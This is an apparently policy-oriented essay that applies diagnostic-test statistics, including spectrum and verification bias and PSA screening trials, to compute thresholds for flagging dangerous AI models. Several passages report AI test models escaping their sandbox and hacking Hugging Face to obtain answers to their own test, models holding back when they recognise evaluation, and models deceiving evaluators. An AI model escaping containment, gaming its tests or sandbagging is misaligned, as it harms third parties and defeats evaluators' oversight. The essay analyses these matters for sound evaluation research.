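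One objection is that these models are specialists. Erben and colleagues say that small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of reasoning, and cite work suggesting that this flexibility improves markedly at around 1.6 billion parameters. A student model that imitates its teacher's mathematics may have learned little else. This is a good reason not to consider the 7-billion-parameter model equal to a frontier model, but it is less reassuring about danger, because a single dangerous capability is enough to make a model dangerous.

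### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They also predict the next symbol in a sequence and improve with more compute, but all of their training goes into one domain, while a general language model's training is spread over law, cookery, programming and many other subjects. The same amount of compute can therefore produce much more ability to design a protein or genome in a specialised model than in a general one, so a threshold calibrated on general models will be too high for specialised ones.

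Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure. That threshold lapsed with the order, and neither the EU nor the three states have adopted an equivalent.

In 2025 the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a family of DNA models. The largest has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, using roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twenty times the order's biological threshold, but only a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used fine-tuned versions of Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They built around 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

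These viruses cannot infect people, and Evo's developers had left animal and plant viruses out of the training data, partly for safety. The experiment doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous by any law's definition. But writing a working viral genome is much closer to the biological danger the laws describe than anything in a general benchmark average. No legal threshold now in force would flag Evo 2, even if it applied to such models.

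### Low-compute models for fraud and disinformation

Other misuse needs very little capability by frontier standards. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on their own hardware. Practically all models of this size are unflagged. By the factor-of-6 approximation, a 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on under 16 trillion.

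Puri first collected scores for over 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and asked how large a model had to be to exceed a given average. For an average of 35%, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that benchmark scores can be misleading, since developers may tune their models to the tests.

The second part of the study examined historical cases, including the automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri broke each campaign down into the posts, images or voice recordings it would need, and measured how much computation a chip from 2017 used to generate them. Ten of these chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign studied, even at the upper estimate. Ordinary business and scientific uses of AI needed more computation than the campaigns did, so restricting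 access to the amount the campaigns needed would also affect many harmless users.

The simulation shows that small models could produce enough of the material. It assumes that the quality would be good enough, which Puri concedes is not fully proven, but one study offers some support. People in that study recognised synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, and the recordings came from lightweight models such as MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters.

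Whether such a model counts as a miss depends on the target condition. Under the state laws, only harm from a single large incident counts. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for losses to business-email scams in 2023, but that total combines a very large number of separate crimes. Most of these models are harmless by the state laws' definition, and the screen correctly does not flag them. A screen for AI-assisted fraud would need to measure something other than training compute.

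### The running example, split by class

The invented population of 1,000 models had 20 dangerous ones, of which the screen flagged 15. Suppose that 74 of the 1,000 are large general models like those in the calibration population, and the remaining 926 are of all the other kinds:

| | Large general models | All others | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 14 | 1 | 15 |
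| Harmless | 60 | 920 | 980 |
| Harmless and flagged | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| **Sensitivity** | **100%** | **17%** | **75%** |
| **Specificity** | **45%** | **99.8%** | **96.4%** |

The overall figures describe neither group well. Among large general models, the screen flags every dangerous model, but also more than half of the harmless ones. Among the others, it misses five of the six dangerous models and raises almost no false alarms, because it flags almost nothing. An investigator who studied only large general models would report a sensitivity of 100%, and applying that figure to the whole population would be spectrum bias.

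Despite the difference in accuracy, the positive predictive value is similar in the two groups, at 30% for large general models (14 of 47) and 33% for the others (1 of 3). This is only because dangerous models are much more common among the large ones (19% against 0.6%). The positive likelihood ratio is about 1.8 for the large models and 77 for the others. A flag therefore adds little to what a large model's size already suggests, but among the other models, where flags are rare, it greatly raises the probability that a model is dangerous.

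### Time as a change of population

Even if legislators had calibrated a threshold perfectly in 2023, it would now apply to a different population of models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute through better data, architectures and training methods. Epoch AI's analysis of the 231 language models suggested that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP of training compute in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in December 2026, below even the EU's threshold.

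The rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls is very uncertain. The LessWrong essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that it falls 60-fold each year, though its author accepts in the discussion that the results span a very wide interval and are sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. At that rate, the drop from 10^26 to below the EU's threshold would take about seven months. With the halving time of eight months, it would take a little over two years. Under either estimate, a fixed threshold becomes less sensitive to a fixed capability over time.

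Cheaper training also lets more developers reach a capability, which changes the mix of dangerous models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) matched the cyber capability that the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI doesn't give the model's training compute, so the finding is evidence that capability spreads quickly, but not that it spreads to models below the compute threshold.

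In the running example, suppose the number of dangerous models outside the large general class grows from 6 to 24, while the large class still has 14. If the threshold and the screen's sensitivity in each class stay the same, the screen flags 14 of the large models and 4 of the others, or 18 out of 38. Its overall sensitivity falls from 75% to 47% because the models outside the large class, which it usually misses, now make up a larger share of the dangerous models.

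Between 2018 and 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to Erben and colleagues. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the target condition is a fixed capability, many of these models may be correctly flagged. But the EU defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the capability needed to qualify rises as the frontier advances. A model correctly flagged in 2023 can later become a false positive even if the model itself hasn't changed. Erben and colleagues believe this has already happened to previous-generation models above 10^25 FLOP, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26.

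A fixed compute threshold can thus become too high for one purpose while becoming too low for another. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to say whether they want to learn what is coming from the frontier or to catch every model with a certain capability.

### Frontier models below the American line

The screen may miss some dangerous models even in the class it was calibrated on, although the example has so far assumed that it catches them all. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the 2020 scaling result, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these had advanced the frontier.

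Developers release many small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so it is not very telling that most fall below the threshold. It matters more that some of the models below it were advancing the frontier. These are large general language models from a leading developer, the kind for which compute is supposed to work best as a screen, and California's threshold does not flag them.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which models fell below the line, by how much, or whether another way of counting would put some of them above it. A model below 10^26 FLOP may also be well above 10^25, in which case the EU's presumption would still apply to it. A model can also advance the frontier without being dangerous. The disclosure is good evidence that 10^26 FLOP no longer separates the most capable models from the rest, but the number of dangerous models below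 the line remains unknown. If 4 of the 14 large dangerous models in the original example had been below it, sensitivity would be 71% in that class and 55% overall.

An incident from the summer of 2026 may not be a false negative for the compute threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI asking the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the incident was not covered because of the models' stage of development. An exclusion of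 that kind can apply even to a model far above the compute threshold.

### "They were only meant for general-purpose models"

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that much of this criticism is unfair, because nobody proposed them for screening DNA models or voice-cloning software. The EU's presumption applies to general-purpose models, and the state laws apply to foundation models. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend compute thresholds for a narrow purpose, picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

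The reply answers part of the criticism, because models outside a law's scope don't belong in the table used to calculate how well that law's screen works. If three of the five missed models in the original example were biological or otherwise narrow, leaving them out would raise sensitivity from 75% (15 of 20) to 88% (15 of 17).

This reply does not help with the other two. Reasoning models and distilled language models are often general-purpose, and so are the Claude models that McCandlish described. The reply also limits a defender to claiming that the screen catches most dangerous general-purpose models, rather than most dangerous models of any kind. A narrow model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it is out of scope, so it needs some other screen. The 2023 order gave biological models their own compute threshold for this reason. California may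 be heading towards wider coverage. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Do developers stay just under the line?

Developers know where the compute threshold is and can plan around it, whereas a tumour cannot respond to a mammogram. If they did, the threshold would change the population of models being screened, and dangerous models would cluster just below it. Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds push developers towards compute-efficient methods and designs that technically comply. They give reasons to expect this but cite no case of a developer doing it.

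No public evidence yet shows that any developer has deliberately kept a model's training compute just below a threshold. Economists who study tax thresholds look for an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below a threshold, with a dip just above it. The same pattern in training compute would be suspicious, but compute figures are currently too few and too rough to reveal it. In 23 cases where Epoch AI had estimates from both the hardware and the parameter count, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side, and would blur any cluster just below the threshold.

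McCandlish's disclosure does not show avoidance either, because compute is expensive and developers have good reason to build better models with less of it whatever the law says. In California, the biggest companies also have less incentive to stay below the threshold than it seems, because a large developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework even if its other models stay below. The incentive is probably stronger for a company whose first model would exceed the threshold, and in the EU, where exceeding its threshold brings the heavier duties for that model.

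## What goes wrong when only flagged cases are checked?

Investigators can recruit the right population and still get a test's accuracy wrong, because they rarely give everyone the reference standard. People who test positive usually go on to a biopsy or a scan, but most of those who test negative don't. If the investigators calculate accuracy from only the people they checked, sensitivity usually comes out too high and specificity too low. This is called verification bias, or *partial* verification bias when part of the study population never gets a reference standard.

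Doctors often have good reasons not to check negative results, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If a PET scan for cancer that has spread from the gullet shows a hotspot, a surgeon can take a sample from it, but if the scan shows none, there is no site to sample. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, can find clots in the lungs but can also cause serious complications, so doctors now consider it unethical for patients at low risk.

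The imbalance can be large. Healio (2014) reported on a meta-analysis of 21 studies of heart tests done during exercise, with 49,006 patients in total. Doctors referred 42.5% of patients with abnormal results for catheterisation, the reference standard, but only 4% of those with normal results.

### Why sensitivity rises and specificity falls

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

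| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

The naive approach ignores everyone who had no biopsy. Of the 55 people with confirmed cancer, 50 had an abnormal scan, which gives a sensitivity of 91%. Of the 60 whose biopsy found no cancer, 35 had a normal scan, which gives a specificity of 58%.

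But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, and only a tenth of those with normal scans did. Cancers that the scan missed are all in the second group, so most of them never enter the calculation. Call the share of positives who are checked *f* and the share of negatives *g*. If the test really has TP true positives and FN missed cases, the study sees about *f* × TP of the first and *g* × FN of the second:

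naive sensitivity = f × TP / (f × TP + g × FN) = TP / (TP + (g/f) × FN)

In the example *g/f* is 0.10 / 0.75, or 0.13, so each missed cancer counts for 13% of what it should. With TN for true negatives and FP for false positives, the same step for specificity gives

naive specificity = TN / (TN + (f/g) × FP)

and here each false positive counts 7.5 times. If *f* and *g* are equal, both errors vanish, even when the investigators check only a small share of each group.

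If an invented heart test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, and doctors checked patients at the rates in the exercise-test studies, the naive sensitivity would be 96% and the naive specificity 27%. Real studies produce similar figures. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Of these, 471 went on to angiography, and all but 44 of them had a positive scan. The naive sensitivity is 97.5% and the naive specificity 14.4%.

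Positive predictive value does not have this error. It is calculated only from people who tested positive, so checking three quarters of them reduces the numerator and denominator by about the same proportion, provided the unchecked quarter were just as likely to have cancer. In the cancer example it is 50 / 75, or 67%, and on that condition it would be about the same if all 100 had a biopsy. Negative predictive value is also unaffected if the people who tested negative and went unchecked were as likely to have cancer as those who were checked. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) simulated 162 situations in which reviewers checked every positive and a random sample of negatives. The naive method overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38, but its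 negative predictive value was off by only 0.2 points, and its positive predictive value was exact.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed how to recover sensitivity and specificity from the two predictive values. Sensitivity is the share of all cases that are both flagged and diseased, divided by the share that are diseased at all. The share that are both flagged and diseased is

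P(flagged) × PPV

where P(flagged) is the proportion of everyone tested who got a positive result, and PPV is the positive predictive value. Diseased people can also be among the unflagged. With NPV for the negative predictive value, a share 1 − NPV of the unflagged are diseased, so the missed cases make up

P(unflagged) × (1 − NPV)

of everyone tested. Adding the two gives the total share with the disease, and therefore

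sensitivity = P(flagged) × PPV / [P(flagged) × PPV + P(unflagged) × (1 − NPV)]

The investigators know P(flagged) and P(unflagged) because everyone had the test. They estimate PPV and NPV from the people they checked. In the cancer example, a fifth of the scans were abnormal, PPV is 67% and NPV is 35 / 40, or 87.5%:

0.2 × 0.667 / (0.2 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 57%

The corresponding formula for specificity gives 91%. After correction, the scan is very specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of the naive result.

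The correction scales up the biopsy results to everyone who was scanned. Biopsies found cancer in 5 of the 40 people they were done on after a normal scan, so we assume that about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans have it. Likewise, 50 cancers among the 75 people biopsied after an abnormal scan become about 67 among all 100 with abnormal scans. Sensitivity is then 67 out of 117.

### What if doctors pick the suspicious negatives?

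Scaling up is valid only if the 40 people who had a biopsy despite a normal scan were typical of the 400. More exactly, Begg and Greenes' correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether they have the disease. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random".

Doctors don't usually choose at random which patients with normal scans to check. A patient who is losing weight and has a family history of cancer is more likely than one who feels fine to get a biopsy, and also more likely to have cancer. The disease rate is therefore higher among the checked negatives than among the unchecked ones. The formula applies that higher rate to everyone with a normal scan, so it overcounts missed cases and underestimates sensitivity. It overestimates sensitivity if the people checked are the healthier ones, as can happen when the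 reference standard is an operation that frail patients can't have.

An extension by Zhou in 1993, which Alonzo (2014) describes in *Verification Bias*, handles this with a ratio: how many times likelier a diseased person is to be checked than a healthy one with the same test result. Applying a ratio to the 400 normal scans, and leaving the abnormal ones as they were, gives:

| Ratio among people with normal scans | Estimated missed cancers | Estimated sensitivity |
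|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 43% |
| 1 (Begg and Greenes) | 50 | 57% |
| 2 | 27 | 71% |
| 5 | 11 | 86% |

If the true ratio were 5, the naive 91% would be closer to the truth than the corrected 57%, but the ratio is rarely known. De Groot and colleagues point out that investigators cannot test the assumption on their own data, because they did not collect the information needed to test it. If they recorded why doctors sent some people for checking, they can improve the correction by applying it separately to, say, patients with and without symptoms. When such reasons affect who is checked, the simple predictive values are biased too.

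Using the correction just because others do looks risky in one of Alonzo's examples. A hospital gave 487 patients with chest pain an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Of the 80 who tested positive, 50 had angiography, which found coronary artery disease in 43. Of the 407 who tested negative, only 28 had angiography, which found the disease in 15. The naive sensitivity is 74%, and the corrected sensitivity is 24%.

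The 24% estimate assumes that more than half of all patients with a normal scan were ill, because 15 of the 28 who were checked were ill. It seems more likely that doctors picked those 28 because something else worried them, in which case 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the data are consistent with any sensitivity from 10% to 83%.

### One missed case more or less

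Even when the assumption holds, the correction can depend on very few people. In their example, Cronin and Vickers changed only how many of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer. Chance alone could easily produce two cancers instead of five, which would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none 100%.

They found the same fragility in published work. A study of a self-administered test for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the reference examination, which found no disease in those who had tested negative. One missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. The usual ways of calculating a margin of error don't help much. One popular method draws repeated samples from the study's data, and if the data contain no missed cases,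 neither will any of the samples.

The problem is finding too few missed cases, not the size of the study as such. A study of a heart scan in 14,273 patients checked under 2% of the negatives but still found 32 missed cases. If it had found 25 or 40 instead, its corrected sensitivity of 65% would have changed by only three points either way.

### When nobody checks the unflagged

If evaluators examine all 50 flagged models in the invented population of 1,000 and none of the other 950, they find 15 dangerous models and 35 harmless ones.

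Every dangerous model the evaluators know of is flagged, so the naive sensitivity is 15/15, or 100%. Every harmless model they know of is also flagged, so the naive specificity is 0/35, or 0%. These numbers don't measure how well the screen works, because flagging 50 models at random would also have given 100% and 0%, as long as the 50 included at least one dangerous model and one harmless one.

The positive predictive value of 30% is still valid, since the evaluators examined every flagged model. The Begg and Greenes formula, however, needs a negative predictive value, and there is nothing to calculate one from. If *M* is the number of dangerous models among the 950,

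sensitivity = 15 / (15 + M)

and *M* could be any whole number from 0 to 950. Sensitivity therefore lies somewhere between 15 / 965, which is 1.6%, and 100%. Specificity lies between 0% and 96.4%, and the two are tied together. A sensitivity of 100% requires that no unflagged model is dangerous, which makes specificity 96.4%. So the naive pair, 100% and 0%, is the one thing the evaluators can rule out.

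*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski and Barnhart, 2003) uses the term "test ignorance region" for the set of all pairs of sensitivity and specificity that fit the data. No statistical method can shrink this region using only the same data.

Nobody thinks that all 950 unflagged models are dangerous, but the data don't rule it out. Any lower limit has to be assumed, and the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the limit chosen. If we assume that at most 1% of unflagged models are dangerous, *M* is at most 9 and sensitivity is at least 62.5%. If we assume at most 5%, *M* could be 47 and sensitivity as low as 24%.

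Another option is to assume a prevalence. Arifin and Yusof mention a method designed for studies that check no negatives at all, in which the only remaining unknown is the share of people who have the disease. For the models, the calculation is

sensitivity = P(flagged) × PPV / prevalence = 0.015 / prevalence

which gives 75% if 2% of all models are dangerous, 50% if 3% are, and 25% if 6% are. The method is sound, but evaluators would need an outside source for the prevalence, or they would have to examine some unflagged models, ideally a random sample.

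A correction can also seem to confirm a sensitivity that nobody has properly checked. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022) compared several ways of screening for prostate cancer. Men had a biopsy if either a blood test or imaging was positive. Correcting for verification bias raised the specificity of every test and barely changed sensitivity. But no man who was negative on all the tests had a biopsy, so the stable sensitivity is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers.

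### Prostate screening, where doctors did check the negatives

The blood test in that study measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. For years, doctors generally recommended a biopsy when the reading was above 4 nanograms per millilitre. Men with lower readings had a biopsy only if something else seemed wrong, usually something the doctor felt when examining the prostate. As a result, few people knew how many cancers the test missed.

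*Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes a 2003 study in which Rinaa Punglia and colleagues estimated how many cancers PSA screening misses. They used records of 6,691 men from a screening programme in St. Louis, of whom 705 (11%) had had a biopsy. Those 705 men had a PSA above 2.6, a suspicious physical examination, or both. The researchers fitted a model that predicted cancer from PSA, age, race, family history and the examination, and used it to estimate how many cancers biopsies would have found in the other men. By this estimate, the usual PSA cut-off missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men.

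The estimate relied on a version of the assumption behind Begg and Greenes' correction that allows for the recorded factors. Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that unrecorded factors might have influenced both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. Also, no man with a PSA below 2.6 and a normal examination had had a biopsy, so the model's estimates for this large group were extrapolated from men who had a higher PSA, an abnormal examination, or both.

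A year later, biopsies of such men were available. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial was testing whether a drug could prevent the disease, and it offered every man who had not developed cancer a biopsy after seven years, whatever his PSA. Thompson, Coltman and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level*, looked at 2,950 men on placebo whose PSA had never exceeded 4 and whose examinations had always been normal. By the usual rule, none of them had needed a biopsy. Cancer turned up in 449 of them, or 15.2%:

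| PSA (nanograms per millilitre) | Share with cancer |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6–1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1–2.0 | 17.0% |
| 2.1–3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1–4.0 | 26.9% |

The risk rises steadily with PSA, with no sign of a safe level below the cut-off. A second paper from the trial, *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Thompson, Ankerst and colleagues, 2005), calculated the test's accuracy using biopsy results for 5,587 men, of whom 1,225 had cancer. At a cut-off of 4.1, sensitivity was 20.5% and specificity was 93.8%. Lowering the cut-off to 2.1 would raise sensitivity to 52.6% but reduce specificity to 72.5%.

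So Punglia and colleagues were right that the test missed most cancers, but their model was less accurate at low PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers noticed that its results for men under 60 implied no cancers among the roughly 2,300 men with a PSA below 0.9. From the trial's biopsies, they estimated well over 100. Leaving out these cancers made the test look better overall than it was. Punglia and colleagues had estimated an area under the curve of 0.86 for men under 60. This is the chance that a man with cancer has a higher reading than a man without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One extra cancer among those 2,300 men would have cut the estimate to 0.78. In the trial, the area under the curve was 0.70 for men under 70.

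Although this trial did the most to remove verification bias, its own figures may also be biased. About a third of the men eligible for the 2005 analysis never had a biopsy, so some verification bias may remain. There is also a spectrum effect, because the trial admitted only men with a PSA of 3 or less and a normal examination. This excluded men whose cancer had already raised their PSA, the easiest cases for the test to detect, so sensitivity is probably higher than 20.5% in men having their first test.

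Other investigators have followed people who tested negative to see who later fell ill, instead of giving them all a biopsy. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* first reports a sensitivity of 86.3% at a cut-off of 4, based on cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Allowing for cancers that had not yet caused symptoms lowered this to 55.4%. That is still far above the trial's figure, but the populations and methods differ, and a biopsy can find small tumours that might never cause symptoms.

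Not everyone agrees that those small tumours should count as misses. An editorial on the 2004 results, summarised by Zepf in *Tips from Other Journals*, argued that a 15% cancer rate was unsurprising because autopsies often find the disease, and that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to matter clinically. Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, meaning the cells looked aggressive under the microscope. PSA is also better at picking out aggressive cancers, with an area under the curve of 0.83 for the highest grades, compared with 0.68 for cancer of any kind.

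## Which AI models are evaluated, and what counts as proof that one is dangerous?

One trial offered men biopsies regardless of their PSA results, which let researchers find out how many cancers the test missed. Nobody has done the same for AI models. Developers, governments and a few outside groups examine models when a law, a company policy or an alarming result prompts them to, and they disagree about what makes a model dangerous and what evidence would prove it.

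### Who examines models in 2026

Developers test many of their own models. The leading companies have published safety frameworks, which name capabilities they consider dangerous and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve such frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine covered how often the company would run evaluations. A company with such a framework has reason to test a new flagship model even if the model's training compute is below a legal threshold, as it was for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

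EU law requires evaluation of models with systemic risk, but California law does not require it for frontier models. Changes to California's SB 53 narrowed the bill, in part by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Two recently signed California laws create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, according to the state's governor. In November 2026 a state report recommended making independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The governor also plans an order that would let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before they pass (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

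The federal government has intervened case by case. It told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. It later asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments, according to *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House then announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not publishing it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what result would count as dangerous.

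To judge a compute screen, one would want to count the evaluated models on each side of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Public records do not allow this even for the models that received the most attention in mid-2026:

| Model | Why outsiders took an interest | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | US government wanted its capabilities assessed before general release | Not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | US government was concerned about its cyber capabilities | Not disclosed |
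| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | US government was concerned about its cyber capabilities | Not disclosed |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | It helped break into another company during a test | Not disclosed |

All four are probably above 10^25, since GPT-4 had already passed that line in 2023. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which of them are above 10^26. Outsiders can work out training totals mostly for open models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which are not the models that governments have been holding back for assessment. California could ease this problem through its Department of Technology, which reviews the definition of a frontier model each year and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

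### Models that attract attention

Nobody is obliged to examine an ordinary unflagged model, so anyone who does usually has a particular reason. For example, the European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold, but something has to bring a model to its attention first. In California, where the threshold is ten times higher, the most thoroughly evaluated unflagged models are probably frontier models from leading developers, which are not typical of models below 10^26.

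This violates the assumption behind Begg and Greenes' correction that the checked negatives are typical of the rest. In the running example, 5 of the 950 unflagged models are dangerous. Suppose evaluators test the 20 unflagged models that worry them most and find 4 of the 5. Applying that rate of 4 in 20 to all 950 would give 190 dangerous models and an estimated sensitivity of 15 out of 205, or 7%. The true figure is 75%. Without the correction, the evaluators would report 15 out of 19, or 79%, which is close only because they tested most of the dangerous unflagged models. If the 20 tests had found only one dangerous model, they would have reported 15 out of 16, or 94%.

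Selection can instead make the corrected sensitivity too high. A developer that chooses which of its small models to show an outside evaluator may choose the ones it expects to pass. The reasons an evaluator tested one unflagged model and not another are rarely public, so even the direction of the error is hard to tell.

### What a capability test can miss

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and records whether it succeeds. Success is usually good evidence of ability, but failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the evaluators may have allowed too few attempts or supplied the wrong tools. Safety training can also interfere with *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability, because a model that can hack may refuse to. When OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability in the summer of 2026, it switched off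 the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the problem mathematically. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and take the highest level that a model demonstrates in testing as the estimate of how dangerous it is. They assume that tests never find a danger that isn't there, so the estimate is a lower bound. How far it falls short depends on how well the tests pick up danger at each level, which they call the test sensitivity rate. If that rate is the same number *k* at every level, a model whose true level is *y* has crossed a line at *y\**, and the tests discover this with probability

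1 − e^(−k × (y − y\*))

The tests have another chance to catch a model at every stretch of the scale between the line and the model's true level. With *k* equal to 1 per unit of severity, they catch 39% of models half a unit above the line, 63% of models one unit above and 95% of models three units above. On a long scale, the estimate is below the true level by 1/*k* on average, or one unit here.

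Bova and colleagues expect the real rate to be hard to measure, but the formula shows why tests are most likely to miss models that are only just dangerous, much as a glucose test makes most of its mistakes near the diagnostic cutoff. If dangerous models trained with little compute tend to be only just dangerous, evaluators will miss a larger share of them than of dangerous high-compute models, even if they run the same tests on every model. This would make the compute screen seem more sensitive than it is.

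A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. More attempts don't solve this, because the model can recognise the test every time. Deceiving evaluators is one of the abilities they test for, so the tests could be least reliable for some of the models that matter most.

Tests can overstate danger too. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated attack on a corporate network in which every model starts from the same fixed point of entry, which they consider the best public proxy for this kind of ability but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. A model can also cheat on a test. According to OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to their own hacking test. A score based on stolen answers would not have measured how well they did the exercises, but breaking into a real company to get the answers was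 strong evidence of hacking ability.

### Each company draws its own line

Even a perfect test needs a threshold for calling a model dangerous, and companies don't share one. Anterola and colleagues compare three leading companies' policies on cyber thresholds as of July 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would add severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automate attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, although the company still evaluates cyber capabilities. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

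To make the thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues propose converting them into expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and a new model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Expected annual harm rises from $10 million to $30 million, so the model adds $20 million. If the developer lets only vetted customers use the model, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $2 million even though its abilities haven't changed.

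Training compute cannot predict who will get access to a model, so how this affects a compute screen's accuracy depends on what "dangerous" means. If it means that a model has an ability, access is irrelevant to the screen's accuracy. If it means that a model adds a certain amount of harm, one model can be dangerous and another not, even with the same compute and abilities, because different people have access to them. Any compute threshold will misclassify one of those two models.

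*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses illustrative assumptions, not measurements, for success rates, attack volumes and access. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Researchers studying compute screens would have to choose one definition of danger before they began and apply it to every model, because collecting the developers' own verdicts would mix several definitions.

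### Trials with people

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help. Researchers can measure this directly with a randomised trial, in which they give some participants access to AI models and compare their success with that of participants without access.

Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices in a laboratory and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial like this is better evidence about practical help than a model's score on written questions, because laboratory work depends on skills that a written answer can't convey.

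A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a sizeable effect. In a hypothetical trial of the same size, with two equal groups and a 10% success rate without AI, the success rate with AI would have to be about 27% for a four-in-five chance of a significant result. If AI doubled the rate to 20%, the difference would more often than not fail to reach significance. When few people succeed in either group, a trial needs many more participants to detect even a large relative improvement.

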